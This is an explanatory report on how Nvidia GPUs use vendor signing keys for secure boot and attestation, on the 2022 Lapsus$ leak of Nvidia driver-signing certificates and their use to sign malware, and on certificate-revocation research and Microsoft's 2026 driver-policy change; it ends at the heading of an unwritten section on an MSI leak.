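# Stolen chip-vendor signing keys and the hardware trust that depends on them

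## The keys a GPU vendor holds and what depends on each

The chips that train and run large AI models, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), start only if the manufacturer has signed their firmware, the lowest layer of software. They can also prove to a remote customer that they are genuine. Both functions depend on cryptographic keys. Nvidia, the leading GPU vendor, holds a small number of private keys. Its chips, and the software that checks them, hold the corresponding public keys and accept any signature that matches. Anyone who copied one of the private keys could therefore produce signatures indistinguishable from Nvidia's. In 2022 the extortion group Lapsus$ stole certificates that Nvidia used to sign drivers, but there is no public evidence that it took the keys that sign firmware or certify chips. Proposals to license AI chips, or to limit where they may run, would increase reliance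 on the same few keys.

### Signatures, certificates and trust anchors

A digital signature involves a pair of keys: a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. To sign a file *m*, the signer computes its hash (a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes) and combines the hash with the private key:

σ = Sign(private key, hash(*m*))

Anyone can then run Verify(public key, hash(*m*), σ), which returns yes or no. Without the private key, nobody can in practice find a σ that passes. A "yes" shows that someone with access to the private key signed exactly this file, but not who signed it or whether the file is safe to run. This is why a stolen signing key is useful to an attacker.

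The check also assumes that the verifier has the right public key. The verifier gets this key from a certificate, which is a signed statement from a certificate authority (CA) that a given public key belongs to a given company, product or device. The verifier also needs a reason to accept the CA's own public key, so a second certificate covers that key, a third may cover the key that signed the second, and so on, forming a certificate chain.

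The chain ends at a root certificate, which is signed with the root key itself. That signature doesn't prove who made the certificate, since anyone can make a self-signed certificate with "Nvidia" written in it. The verifier trusts the root only because it already holds a copy of it, or a hash of that copy. This is the trust anchor, which establishes the public key that the verifier accepts without further proof. Once a thief has a vendor key, it matters a great deal where the matching anchor is stored and who can change it.

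Secure boot checks signatures as a machine starts up. A small piece of code, usually in read-only memory, runs first and checks the signature on the next piece before handing over control. That piece then checks the one after it. If a check fails, the sequence stops. Many devices also *measure* each stage by recording its hash in protected storage, which leaves evidence of what ran.

Attestation sends that evidence to a remote verifier. The device signs a report of its identity and measurements, and the verifier checks the signature, follows the certificates up to an anchor and compares the measurements with a list of good ones. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the industry body behind many of these standards, says the verifier must have privileges to grant or withhold. Attestation does nothing for security if the verifier only writes the results to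 a log that nobody reads.

### How an H100 starts

Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU of the company's Hopper generation, uses all of this in its confidential-computing mode. The mode is for customers who rent a GPU in somebody else's data centre and don't want the operator to see their data. The customer's programs run in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts so that the rest of the server can't read it, and the GPU has to join that protected space. An operator with full control of the server could try to load altered firmware onto the GPU before it joins. Secure boot is meant to prevent this, and attestation lets the customer confirm that it did.

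Nvidia's white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), outlines how this works: a root of trust on the die verifies a key fused into the GPU, secure boot admits only firmware that Nvidia has signed, and hardware then blocks changes to the loaded firmware until the next reset. Much of the detail comes from outside the company. For *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2026), a team from IBM Research and Ohio State University instrumented Nvidia's open-source kernel driver to follow its exchanges with the GPU, captured attestation reports and certificates from Nvidia's attestation software, and compared their findings with the company's patents. They could read the messages and certificates directly, but had to infer what happens inside the GPU because its firmware is closed.

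The boot order comes from an informal reply in a developer-forum thread, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?* (2024). Gu and colleagues identify the respondent as an Nvidia engineer. The respondent gave the sequence as an external root-of-trust chip (if the board has one), then the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), then the GPU System Processor (GSP), then a security processor called SEC2. The last three are small processors on the H100 die.

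The external chip is a separate controller on the board, which Gu and colleagues identify as Microchip's CEC1736. It controls the flash memory that holds the GPU's firmware, including updates to it. It starts first and authenticates the FSP's firmware. The FSP then starts from its boot ROM, code built into the silicon that no update can alter, and authenticates the same firmware again. On a board without the external chip, only the boot ROM checks the FSP's firmware.

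The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the next stage for both Hopper and its successor, Blackwell. By the time the driver loads on the host computer, the FSP has finished its own start-up. The driver sends it a message with the memory address of a small firmware image, the image's hash, an RSA public key and an RSA signature. The FSP checks the signature and starts the image, which Gu and colleagues call the "first mutable code" because it is the first part of the GSP's start-up that Nvidia can revise. This code authenticates and launches the GSP's main firmware, the resource manager that acts as the GPU's control plane.

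The public key arrives in the same message as the firmware. If the FSP checked the signature against that key alone, an attacker could pass the check by sending their own key with firmware signed to match. The FSP must therefore compare the key, or a hash of it, with something already in the chip. The Linux kernel documentation does not specify what that is or where it is stored. According to Nvidia's *Understanding Security*, the root of trust on its automotive chips consists of the boot ROM and fuses programmed by Nvidia, which are bits that cannot be reset once set. The H100 probably follows the same pattern, but that is an inference from a different product line.

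SEC2 comes last, and the sources differ on how it fits into the boot sequence. According to the forum answer, the GSP starts SEC2. The kernel documentation leaves SEC2 out of the path to the resource manager, which is compatible with the forum answer because SEC2 could start afterwards. Gu and colleagues also found signs in Nvidia's driver code that SEC2 can start the GSP from Blackwell onwards. The sources also disagree about which processor signs attestation reports. Nvidia's patents point to SEC2 and a 2023 Nvidia talk points to the FSP, while the engineer in the forum thread said a partition of the GSP's firmware signs them. Gu and colleagues think the choice between SEC2 and the FSP makes no difference to security, as both are inside the trusted boundary. The choice seems not to matter for stolen keys either, because whichever processor signs the reports, trust in its firmware ultimately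 depends on Nvidia's signature.

The GSP's firmware normally ships inside the driver package. The computer's operating system checks the driver's signature and the GPU checks the firmware's, using different keys. Someone able to sign a driver in Nvidia's name could therefore alter the driver but would still have no way of getting altered firmware past the FSP.

### How an H100 proves what it is

Secure boot protects the GPU from bad firmware, but remote customers can't see it happen. For them to verify it, the H100 needs an identity, so during manufacture Nvidia burns a unique, permanent device identity key into the chip's fuses. Nvidia also issues a matching certificate showing that the key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU.

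The identity key does not sign attestation reports. At start-up the GPU derives a second key pair, the attestation key, by mixing its fused secret with the measurements of particular firmware. Schematically:

attestation key = *f*(fused secret, firmware measurement)

A chip derives the same key whenever it runs the same firmware, and a different key if the firmware changes. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key. Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, which lists everything the company's verifiers test, includes a check that the firmware identifier in this certificate matches the one in the report.

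A verifier, which may run inside the customer's own virtual machine, first collects the certificates. Gu and colleagues found five, listed below in order with their sources.

| Certificate | Whose key it covers | Who signs it | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | This GPU's attestation key | This GPU's device identity key | The GPU |
| Device identity | This GPU's device identity key | Nvidia's provisioner CA | The GPU |
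| Provisioner | The CA that certifies individual GPUs | Nvidia's model CA | The Nvidia driver |
| Model | The CA for the chip model | Nvidia's root CA | The Nvidia driver |
| Root | Nvidia's root key | Itself | The Nvidia driver, then replaced by a local copy |

The whole scheme depends on the replacement in the last row. The verifier discards the root certificate that the driver supplied and uses the copy that came with its own software, then checks the signatures from the device identity certificate upwards. If it used the driver's root, a tampered driver could supply a false root with a false chain beneath it, and every signature would pass.

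A signature can be valid even though Nvidia has revoked the certificate behind it. The verifier therefore checks each certificate's status with a server that Nvidia runs, using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). According to Nvidia's *Releases*, the service opened in July 2023 with support for H100 device certificates and manifests, and added support for the switches that link GPUs in August 2024. The server returns a signed status of "good", "revoked" or "unknown" for each certificate, along with a validity period. The example response in Nvidia's *API Documentation*, from September 2024, is valid for one day, so a verifier that reuses such a response could miss a revocation for up to a day. Verifiers can also include a random number in the query and check that the reply contains it, which stops an attacker from replaying an old "good" response.

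The key that signs these answers also needs a certificate. In the example, an Nvidia authority named for "Reference Value", part of the hierarchy behind the reference manifests, issued the certificate, which is valid from October 2023 to October 2026. The certificate carries a standard marker that exempts it from revocation checks. Some such exemption is unavoidable, because otherwise each answer would need another answer to support it. But it means that Nvidia relies on one of its own keys to announce that another has been stolen.

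After accepting the certificate chain, the verifier requests the report and sends a fresh random number so that an old report can't be reused. The report contains 64 measurement records. Each record contains a measurement specification, a size and the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. A separate block lists the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware. The verifier uses the attestation certificate to check the signature on the whole report.

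The verifier then checks whether those 64 hashes match what genuine firmware should produce. It uses the two version identifiers to download two reference manifests from Nvidia, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS, which list the expected measurements. Each manifest comes with a signature and a certificate chain, which the verifier completes with a second locally stored root certificate, separate from the root for devices. The verifier also checks these certificates for revocation, confirms that the two manifests do not cover the same record, and compares every measurement with the allowed values. If everything matches, the customer can switch the GPU to its ready state. Until then, the GPU runs no programs in this mode, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur.

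A mismatch shows only that the GPU's state is not on Nvidia's list, which can be incomplete. Some Hopper GPUs, for example, repair faulty channels in their own memory, which changes their measurements. Older drivers did not recognise the new values, so genuine, uncompromised GPUs failed attestation, and Nvidia issued an advisory explaining that no security flaw was involved. It would be worse if Nvidia's signature were on a manifest that listed bad firmware as good, because GPUs running that firmware would pass the comparison.

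Nvidia can also tell verifiers to distrust a firmware version, without touching any chip that runs it, by withdrawing the version's manifest. Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* gives this as a purpose of the revocation service. Verifiers stop accepting a manifest once its signing certificate is revoked. A certificate hold is milder. In the general standard for certificates it is a reversible suspension, and Nvidia's verifiers attach a warning to the result when they encounter one. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists the manifest status of each firmware version.

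Customers can choose where GPU evidence is checked, but they have limited ability to avoid depending on Nvidia's servers, and the signatures are Nvidia's in every case. Nvidia offers both a local verifier and a remote attestation service that checks the evidence and returns a signed result. Intel's verification service can check GPU evidence locally, but it still gets the manifests and certificate status from Nvidia. For sites with no outside connection, Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* keeps copies of the manifests and certificate status on the premises, under an agreement with Nvidia.

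### Five kinds of key

"Nvidia's signing key" can refer to at least five important kinds of key, so reports of a theft are easy to misread if they don't specify which kind was stolen.

A computer's operating system accepts a driver as Nvidia's if it is signed with Nvidia's driver-signing key. This is the kind of key that was exposed in 2022. Nertney and Mandakolathur trace the checks involved, which start with a set of certificates stored on the motherboard, often preloaded from operating-system vendors such as Microsoft, Red Hat and Canonical. The start-up firmware uses these certificates to check the bootloader, and further checks cover the kernel and then the drivers. A confidential virtual machine repeats most of this process for itself.

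A firmware-signing key lets the GPU verify that its firmware comes from Nvidia. Nvidia says it has authenticated the firmware on its data-centre GPUs since the Volta V100, three generations before the H100 offered full confidential computing.

Signatures made with the device-identity CA keys, which have a root key at the top, let a verifier confirm that a particular key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU. Below the CA keys, each chip has its own identity key, stored in fuses, and its own attestation key, derived at start-up. These per-device keys are inside hardware that customers own, whereas Nvidia's other private keys stay, or should stay, with Nvidia. Signatures made with a manifest-signing key let a verifier confirm that a given list of measurements came from Nvidia.

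| Key | Who checks its signatures | Where the trust anchor sits | Who can change the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver signing | The operating system, on the host and again in the virtual machine | Certificate stores of the operating system and motherboard | Operating-system and motherboard vendors; usually also the machine's administrator |
| Firmware signing | The FSP and later boot stages; the external chip where there is one | Inside the GPU, probably in boot ROM or fuses; the external chip needs an anchor of its own | Nobody, for whatever is in ROM; for the rest, only what Nvidia built in at manufacture |
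| Device-identity CA | The attestation verifier | A root certificate stored with the verifier | Whoever supplies or updates the verifier: Nvidia, a third party or the customer |
| Per-device (identity and attestation) | The attestation verifier | None of its own; trust comes from the device-identity root | Same as for the device-identity CA; the fused key itself never changes |
| Manifest signing | The attestation verifier | A separate root certificate stored with the verifier | Whoever supplies or updates the verifier |

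The table's entries about verifiers are based on Gu and colleagues' observations and Nvidia's documentation. Its entries about the firmware anchor have the weakest support because no public description of the H100 specifies the anchor precisely.

For driver signing, Nvidia is a publisher in a system that other companies run, so an outside certificate authority or an operating-system vendor can act against a stolen key whether or not Nvidia does. No outside company can do this for the GPU's own boot and attestation, because Nvidia is the root of trust. Recovery from a stolen root key would have to begin with Nvidia and then reach every place that holds the old trust anchor. For attestation, the anchor is in copies of software, which people can update, but for firmware it is in the chips themselves.

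The list of five isn't quite complete. Another key signs the responses to revocation checks, and customers who rely on Nvidia's remote attestation service also rely on the key that signs its results.

### Newer chips, and where the root keys are

Blackwell has broadly the same design. Nvidia's white paper describes the root of trust and secure boot for both generations together, and its release notes list confidential computing on a single Blackwell B200 as generally available, provided the local verifier is recent enough. Nvidia's documentation is partly out of date, as the chip architecture check in its list of checks still mentions only Ampere and Hopper.

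Nvidia is adding roots for other and later products. It runs one certificate hierarchy for its devices, called Device Identity Services, and another for manifests in a newer format called CoRIM. The CoRIM hierarchy has three levels: a root, an authority for each product, and the signer of the manifest (Nvidia, 2025). Nvidia's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* lists a further "Platform Identity" root, with intermediate authorities for the switch trays of its VR NVL systems, and prints the hash of each certificate so that customers can check their copies. With more roots, Nvidia has more secrets to guard, but less depends on each one. These additions do not let customers install their own root. For the external root-of-trust chips, Nvidia (2026) rules out attestation certificates from anyone else.

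Nvidia's protection of its root keys can be compared with common practice. Entrust (2026), a company that sells equipment for this purpose, says the usual practice is to keep a root CA offline and its key inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs without releasing the key. Entrust adds that keeping a root offline is optional, and that the choice reflects how much the root protects.

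Nvidia's technical documentation for its GPUs does not describe how the company stores their root keys. The closest information is in a table that Nvidia (2026) published for the security chips in its switch trays. The table lists the identity root as "stored and managed by the ISS ORCA service", an internal system that it does not explain. The second-level key is in another internal system at Nvidia's headquarters. Third-level keys, which certify individual devices, exist in multiple instances for the manufacturing facilities. The table does not show whether the root is offline, whether a hardware security module holds it, or how many people must cooperate to use it.

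The third level is perhaps the more interesting disclosure, because a key that certifies every device coming off a production line has to be available whenever the line is running. A root key can stay offline in a vault most of the time, since it signs only a handful of certificates. If Nvidia provisions its GPUs on the production line, which the certificate chain suggests but does not prove, some of the keys that can certify a chip as genuine are in regular use at factories, well away from the root key.

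## The 2022 theft of Nvidia's driver-signing certificates

In February 2022 Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network, copied many internal files and began to publish them. The files included two code-signing certificates that Nvidia's developers had used for drivers, and their private keys. The certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows would still load a new driver signed with either of them. Malware signed in Nvidia's name appeared within about a day of the leak.

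### The break-in and the demands

Nvidia dated the incident to 23 February. According to Fox Business' *Nvidia employee credentials, company data leaked in cybersecurity incident*, a company spokesperson said the intruder had taken employee credentials and some proprietary information and was leaking them online. The spokesperson also said Nvidia had no evidence of ransomware, which is software that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. Lapsus$ stole files and threatened to publish them, but some coverage, such as Vumetric's *Nvidia’s Stolen Code-Signing Certs Used to Sign Malware* (2022), called the incident a ransomware attack.

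On 24 February Lapsus$ claimed to have had administrator access to several Nvidia systems for about a week and to have copied 1 terabyte of data. *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse* (2022) lists the claimed contents as hardware schematics, driver source code, firmware, documentation and internal development tools. The group released 20 gigabytes as proof, but Nvidia did not confirm the total.

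The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023), a US government study, counted eight to ten known members of Lapsus$ as of April 2022, mainly in the United Kingdom and Brazil, some of them teenagers. The Board received no evidence that a state was behind the group. Lapsus$ and similar groups tricked employees, bought stolen login details and took over phone numbers to intercept login codes. These findings cover many attacks, so they are only a guide to what happened at Nvidia, but they suggest that the people who stole the keys had fairly ordinary tools and were not a well-funded intelligence service.

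Lapsus$ first wanted Nvidia to remove a limit on cryptocurrency mining from its gaming cards. On 1 March, according to Vumetric, it changed its demands and told Nvidia to make its drivers open source. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* gives the deadline as Friday 4 March and says Lapsus$ threatened to publish everything it had if Nvidia missed it.

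### The mining limiter

Lapsus$ wanted Nvidia to remove a limit called Lite Hash Rate, an early example of a GPU vendor restricting what customers could do with chips they had bought. Miners earned the cryptocurrency Ethereum by computing enormous numbers of hashes, which GPUs did well, and they bought so many GPUs that people who wanted the cards for games could hardly find one. Nvidia responded in 2021 by shipping RTX 30 series cards that detected Ethereum mining and slowed down.

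The limit roughly halved the mining rate of the first such card, the RTX 3060. Nvidia said at the time that a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware prevented anyone from removing the limit. The limit therefore depended on the GPU's firmware signature checks, which kept owners from loading firmware without it.

Signature checks do not protect against a vendor's own mistakes. In March 2021 Nvidia published a developer driver that still contained internal test code, which lifted the mining limit on some RTX 3060 systems. The driver was genuine, so it passed every check. Miners also looked for ways to evade the mining detection without altering signed code, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most of the restricted cards.

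Lapsus$ asked Nvidia to issue a firmware update that removed the limit. It also released a tool that it said bypassed the limit without changing the card's firmware. Both details are weak evidence that the group did not have Nvidia's firmware-signing key, since anyone with that key could have altered the firmware and signed it. But even a group with the key might have asked for an official update, because it would have reached far more cards with far less effort.

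The limiter ended because Ethereum switched in September 2022 to a way of confirming transactions that needs no mining. The following month, users reported that a new Nvidia driver no longer slowed their cards.

### What leaked

Nvidia's signing certificates are public, because the company attaches one to every driver it signs. News reports used "stolen certificates" as shorthand for the certificates and their private keys. The malware that followed confirms that the leak included the keys.

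The certificate authority VeriSign had issued both certificates to Nvidia Corporation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware*. Bill Demirkapi, a security researcher at Zoom, warned that Windows would still accept them for drivers. A few hours later, another researcher, Florian Roth, pointed to malware signed with them on VirusTotal, where people upload suspicious files for antivirus programs to scan. ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware* dates the first samples to one day after the leak.

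The samples were mostly well-known tools with a new signature, including Mimikatz, which extracts passwords from a computer's memory, and Cobalt Strike beacons, which give an intruder remote control. Vumetric's *Malware now using stolen NVIDIA code signing certificates* (2022) reports that researchers probably uploaded some samples to test whether the stolen certificates worked, while others came from real attacks. The early count of samples is therefore a poor measure of the harm the leak caused.

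None of this malware involved GPUs. Windows checks a driver's signature whether or not the computer has the hardware the driver is for, so a malicious "Nvidia" driver could load on a machine with no Nvidia chip. Even on a machine with one, the driver-signing keys gave no control over the GPU's firmware.

Public reports of the theft don't mention any firmware-signing or device-identity keys among the stolen material. Lapsus$ claimed to have firmware and "everything about Falcon", a security technology built into Nvidia's GPUs to stop anyone from misprogramming them. If the claim was true, the files could have helped someone look for flaws in the code that checks signatures. But a sound signature scheme stays secure even if an attacker has its source code and documentation, as long as the private key stays secret.

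Nvidia's more important keys could have been stolen without any report of it. In early March 2022, Nvidia had confirmed only the theft of employee passwords and some proprietary information, and Lapsus$ had shown a small fraction of what it claimed to hold. A thief with a firmware-signing key might also have kept quiet about it.

### Why the expired certificates still worked

Drivers run in the kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system, where malicious code can switch off security software. By default, Windows therefore loads only drivers whose signatures chain to an authority it trusts.

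The leaked keys should have been useless for signing new files because their certificates had expired. When developers sign a program, they can ask an outside time-stamping authority to add a signed statement of the date. Kim, Kwon and Dumitras explain in *Certified Malware* (2017) that this lets the program keep working after its certificate expires, because the timestamp shows that the developer signed it while the certificate was valid. A criminal who signs a file in 2022 with a certificate that expired in 2018 cannot get an accurate timestamp dated before it expired, so the signature should fail.

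Windows made an exception for older driver certificates. Demirkapi told ITPro that Windows requires a timestamp if the CA issued the certificate after 29 July 2015. For older certificates, Windows accepts the driver without one, even after the certificate has expired. The exception was meant to keep old devices working, but it applies regardless of when the driver was signed, so a driver written in 2022 could qualify.

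A stricter rule had applied to new drivers since Windows 10 version 1607, released in 2016. Some accounts describe this rule as a requirement for an extended-validation (EV) certificate, which a CA issues only after a more thorough identity check. Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy* describes the current process more fully. A vendor needs an EV certificate to register with Microsoft, and then submits its driver and test results. Microsoft signs the driver with its own certificate, so the vendor's signing key alone is not enough.

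That rule would have stopped the Nvidia-signed malware, but it had exceptions, which a post on TechPowerUp quotes from Microsoft. Windows still accepted a driver signed only with a vendor's certificate if the owner had upgraded the PC from an earlier release of Windows, if Secure Boot was off, or if a CA that Microsoft supported had issued the certificate before 29 July 2015. On a newly installed system with Secure Boot on, acceptance therefore depended on the certificate's issue date.

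Both Nvidia certificates met that date and so qualified for the exception, though reports at the time disagreed about this. Vumetric's *Leaked stolen Nvidia key can sign Windows malware* (2022) counted only the certificate that expired in 2014, because the other had expired after the cut-off, but the expiry date is irrelevant to the rule. Tom's Hardware treated the 2014 certificate as the more dangerous one and said that all the malware seen up to then used it. ThreatDown gives the validity periods as 2011 to 2014 and 2015 to 2018, and says that the later certificate met the cut-off by two days. Demirkapi also treated both as exempt.

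The exception for certificates issued before the cut-off also applied to new installations, so newer computers were at risk too. *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse* suggested that only old computers were at risk, because neither certificate was of the EV type.

### The revocation-date problem

The usual remedy for a stolen signing key is for the CA to revoke its certificate. This is difficult for software because the same key has normally signed legitimate programs that people still use. The CA must decide whether to revoke the certificate and, if so, from what date.

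Suppose the CA issued the certificate at time *i* and revokes it with effect from time *r*. A program whose trusted timestamp shows that somebody signed it at time *t*, before the certificate expired, remains valid if

*i* ≤ *t* < *r*

and becomes invalid if *t* is equal to or later than *r*. Revocation may happen years after the signing, and the CA can set *r* to a date in the past.

*The Broken Shield* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two policies for revoking a certificate. In a *hard* revocation, the CA sets the revocation date to the certificate's issue date, which invalidates every signature ever made with the key, including the publisher's own. In a *soft* revocation, it picks a later date, ideally just before the thief first used the key, so that software the publisher signed earlier keeps working. But the CA may not know when the thief started. If it picks too late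 a date, signatures on malware with an earlier timestamp stay valid even though the certificate is on the revocation list.

Kim and colleagues found 5,410 revoked certificates in a collection of 145,582, and CAs had chosen soft revocation for about 83% of those revoked. The team had information about signed files for 891 of the soft revocations. In 45 of these, the CA had chosen a revocation date later than the earliest known malware, which left 250 malicious files valid. (The paper's summary gives higher figures, 62 certificates and 402 files.) The dates were between one and 1,019 days too late. These figures are minimums, since the team could count only malware that somebody had found.

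In 2015, Kotzias, Matic and colleagues had already shown that timestamped malware could still pass validation after a certificate authority (CA) revoked its certificate. They proposed hard revocation, which takes effect from the certificate's date of issue and so invalidates everything signed with it, including legitimate software. Borecraft describes an incident in which an attacker obtained EV code-signing certificates from the CA DigiCert. DigiCert revoked 60 certificates with effect from their dates of issue, each within 24 hours of identifying it. Hard revocation doesn't affect legitimate software if only the attacker has used the certificate, but Nvidia had signed years of drivers with its certificates, and hard revocation would invalidate those signatures too.

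Both of Nvidia's stolen certificates had expired years before the theft, so for files with a timestamp, the expiry date already separates Nvidia's signatures from the thieves' without any revocation. But Windows also accepted drivers without a timestamp under its exception, and the signature on such a file doesn't show whether Nvidia made it in 2013 or a criminal made it in 2022. Windows could only accept or reject all such files, unless someone listed the genuine drivers individually.

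### What Microsoft did, and what criminals did

ThreatDown thought Microsoft might hesitate to block the certificates because doing so could stop legitimate Nvidia drivers. In March 2022 Microsoft left the blocking to administrators. Petri quotes David Weston, Microsoft's head of operating-system security, recommending Windows Defender Application Control, which lets an organisation control what software its computers run. An administrator could write a rule that rejected the leaked certificates or allowed only specific versions of Nvidia's driver. Roth and another researcher, Mehmet Ergene, published search rules for security teams to find files signed with the stolen keys. These measures helped organisations with staff who could write such policies, but did little for home users.

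Revocation by the CA would not have been enough to stop Windows from loading drivers signed with the stolen certificates. Windows does not enforce every expiry or revocation when it checks drivers, as Demirkapi had explained in a conference talk before the leak. Microsoft also has to update each computer. Sophos' *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain* describes a blocklist that Microsoft distributes with security updates, after which the kernel refuses to load the listed drivers.

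The certificate was probably revoked between March and late 2022, but the exact date is uncertain. In March, ITPro and Petri were still hoping for revocation. Late that year, Sophos called the certificate "now-revoked" but gave no date.

The best-documented criminal use of the key was by the Cuba ransomware group. Before encrypting a victim's files, the attackers ran a tool called BURNTCIGAR to shut down the victim's security software, which required a kernel driver. In February 2022 the security company Mandiant reported that BURNTCIGAR used a genuine but flawed driver from the antivirus company Avast. In August Palo Alto Networks, another security company, reported that the attackers had replaced it with their own driver, signed with Nvidia's expired certificate.

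Sophos later investigated an attack that used a similar driver, and found eleven versions of it on VirusTotal. One, uploaded on 20 September 2022, carried Nvidia's signature. Three carried signatures from two Chinese companies. The other seven carried Microsoft's signature, because the attackers had somehow got them through its approval process. An archive found with one of the related drivers contained a list of 186 program names from security products, presumably the processes to shut down. In the attack Sophos investigated, the driver failed to shut down Sophos' software.

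The upload dates do not fit neatly with Sophos's interpretation that the attackers were moving to more trusted signatures, from stolen certificates to ones of doubtful origin and then to Microsoft's. The first version with a Microsoft signature was uploaded on 9 August, six weeks before the Nvidia-signed one, although an upload date records only when somebody submitted a file, not when the attackers began using it. The attackers seem to have used whichever signature they could get. Nvidia's key was convenient but replaceable, so blocking it would have hindered them little.

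Malware carrying the leaked certificate has continued to appear. MalwareBazaar, a public collection of malware samples, recorded 45 matches between 7 March 2022 and 19 March 2026 for one of Roth's search rules, which looks for files that carry the certificate and have a compilation date after 1 March 2022. That count is low, but it includes only files that people chose to submit. A match also does not mean that Windows loaded the file.

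### Other stolen certificates

The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, the worm discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium-enrichment plant. Its drivers carried valid signatures from Realtek and JMicron, two Taiwanese chip companies with offices close to each other. VeriSign revoked Realtek's certificate in July 2010, and within days researchers found a related driver signed with JMicron's. Stuxnet's attackers wanted to go unnoticed, and a key used that carefully may stay in use until somebody finds the malware. Publishing a key, as Lapsus$ did, attracts many more users but alerts its owner and the CA at once.

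Most thefts are closer to Stuxnet in this respect. In *Certified Malware*, Kim, Kwon and Dumitras selected a group of files for close study from about 1.05 million signed malicious files in data from the antivirus company Symantec. Security Affairs' *Malware signed with stolen Digital code-signing certificates continues to bypass security software* gives that group as 325 samples, 189 of them with valid signatures. The researchers identified 72 certificates whose keys attackers had probably stolen or misused. Eight of the publishers confirmed this, and five of them had not known until the researchers contacted them.

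Attackers can also get malware signed without stealing the key. The same study describes malware that infected developers' computers and inserted itself into programs before the developers signed them. Variants of the malware could spread from 180 such computers to 93,016 others. The researchers also estimated that 80% of the abused certificates remained a threat for more than 5.6 years after their first use on malware. That estimate included certificates that no CA ever revoked.

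*The Broken Shield* measured the delay more directly. For five months in 2017, its researchers downloaded revocation lists every day to see when each certificate appeared. They matched 254 of the newly revoked certificates with malware on VirusTotal and counted the days from the malware's first detection to the revocation. The median delay was 38 days, but a few very slow cases, the longest of which took 1,553 days, raised the average to 171. Industry rules at the time gave a CA seven days to revoke a certificate after somebody alerted it to the abuse, unless the certificate's owner had a good reason for delay. Some delays may have arisen because nobody told the CA. The sample also leaves out every certificate that no CA had revoked, so the true delays were probably longer.

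To estimate how many abused certificates nobody had noticed, the team borrowed a method that biologists use to count wild animals. Suppose Symantec's data contain *n*₁ certificates that have signed malware, VirusTotal's contain *n*₂, and *p* certificates appear in both. If the two samples are independent, the share of VirusTotal's certificates that Symantec also saw, *p*/*n*₂, should be close to the share of all such certificates that Symantec saw. The total is then approximately

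*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *p*

The weekly estimates ranged from 1,004 to 1,786 unrevoked certificates in use on malware, on average 2.74 times as many as the two sources had observed. Security companies share samples, which makes *p* too large and *N* too small, so the researchers treat the result as a lower bound.

More recent data show little improvement in how often CAs revoke abused certificates. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, analysed 3.2 million signed malicious files, most of them from after 2017. Publicly trusted CAs had issued 11,797 of the certificates used on malware and revoked only 17.6% of them. The 2017 study's figure was 24%, but it was based on just 111 certificates, so the decline may not be real. More than 91,000 of the malware files still passed Microsoft's signature-checking tool, including its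 revocation check.

Zhao and colleagues also separated stolen keys from certificates that criminals had obtained under false or borrowed identities. Malware signed with stolen keys went undetected for an average of 66 days after signing, compared with 25 days for malware signed with certificates in another company's name and 39 days for certificates in an invented name. More than three-quarters of the stolen certificates were still used to sign harmless software after the theft, which suggests that their owners had not noticed. The researchers could classify only a small minority of the certificates in this way, so these figures may not hold for the rest.

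By these standards, Nvidia's case should have been among the easier ones. The thieves announced the theft themselves, and the certificates had expired, so Nvidia no longer needed them to sign new drivers. The obstacle was that Windows still trusted a whole class of old certificates.

### The end of default trust in 2026

Microsoft removed that trust by default in 2026, four years after the leak. Waxman (2026) announced the change for Microsoft in *Advancing Windows driver security*. Under the old cross-signed programme, which dated from the early 2000s, outside CAs issued certificates to driver publishers, and each publisher had to guard its own signing key. Waxman says this led to abuse and credential theft. Microsoft had deprecated the programme in 2021 and all its certificates had since expired, but Windows still accepted them in some circumstances.

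Under the new policy, introduced in the April 2026 update, Windows loads a driver only if Microsoft has tested and signed it or if it is covered by an allow list of reputable older drivers. Microsoft chose the entries using two years of data on the drivers that Windows computers actually load. This partly solves the problem of drivers without timestamps, because Microsoft has decided in advance which old drivers to accept and Windows no longer has to infer from a signature whether they are genuine. However, the list can include whole publishers as well as individual drivers, and Microsoft has not said in Waxman's announcement or on its support page how the list treats Nvidia's old certificates.

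The policy starts in an evaluation mode on each computer, in which Windows records the drivers that the policy would block but still loads them. Waxman's announcement set the evaluation at 100 hours of use and three restarts, or two restarts on a server. Microsoft's current support page gives 250 hours, about a month at eight hours a day. If a driver that breaks the policy loads during this time, both counters return to zero. A computer that regularly uses an old, unlisted driver may therefore never reach enforcement, and would then keep accepting other drivers from the old programme, possibly including malicious ones.

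The change applies to Windows 11 from version 24H2 and Windows Server from 2025, so older versions keep the old rules. Administrators can also switch the policy off. At first they had to disable Secure Boot temporarily to do so, but since the July 2026 update they need only run one command and restart. This helps people with old scanners or printers, but it also weakens the policy against an intruder who already has administrator rights, which malware normally needs to install a driver.

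Organisations that write drivers for their own use can also add their own signing key to the ones the kernel trusts, provided that they sign the policy with a key enrolled in the computer's Secure Boot settings. On those machines, which drivers may run depends on who holds the Secure Boot keys.

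## The MSI leak and boot keys fixed in fuses

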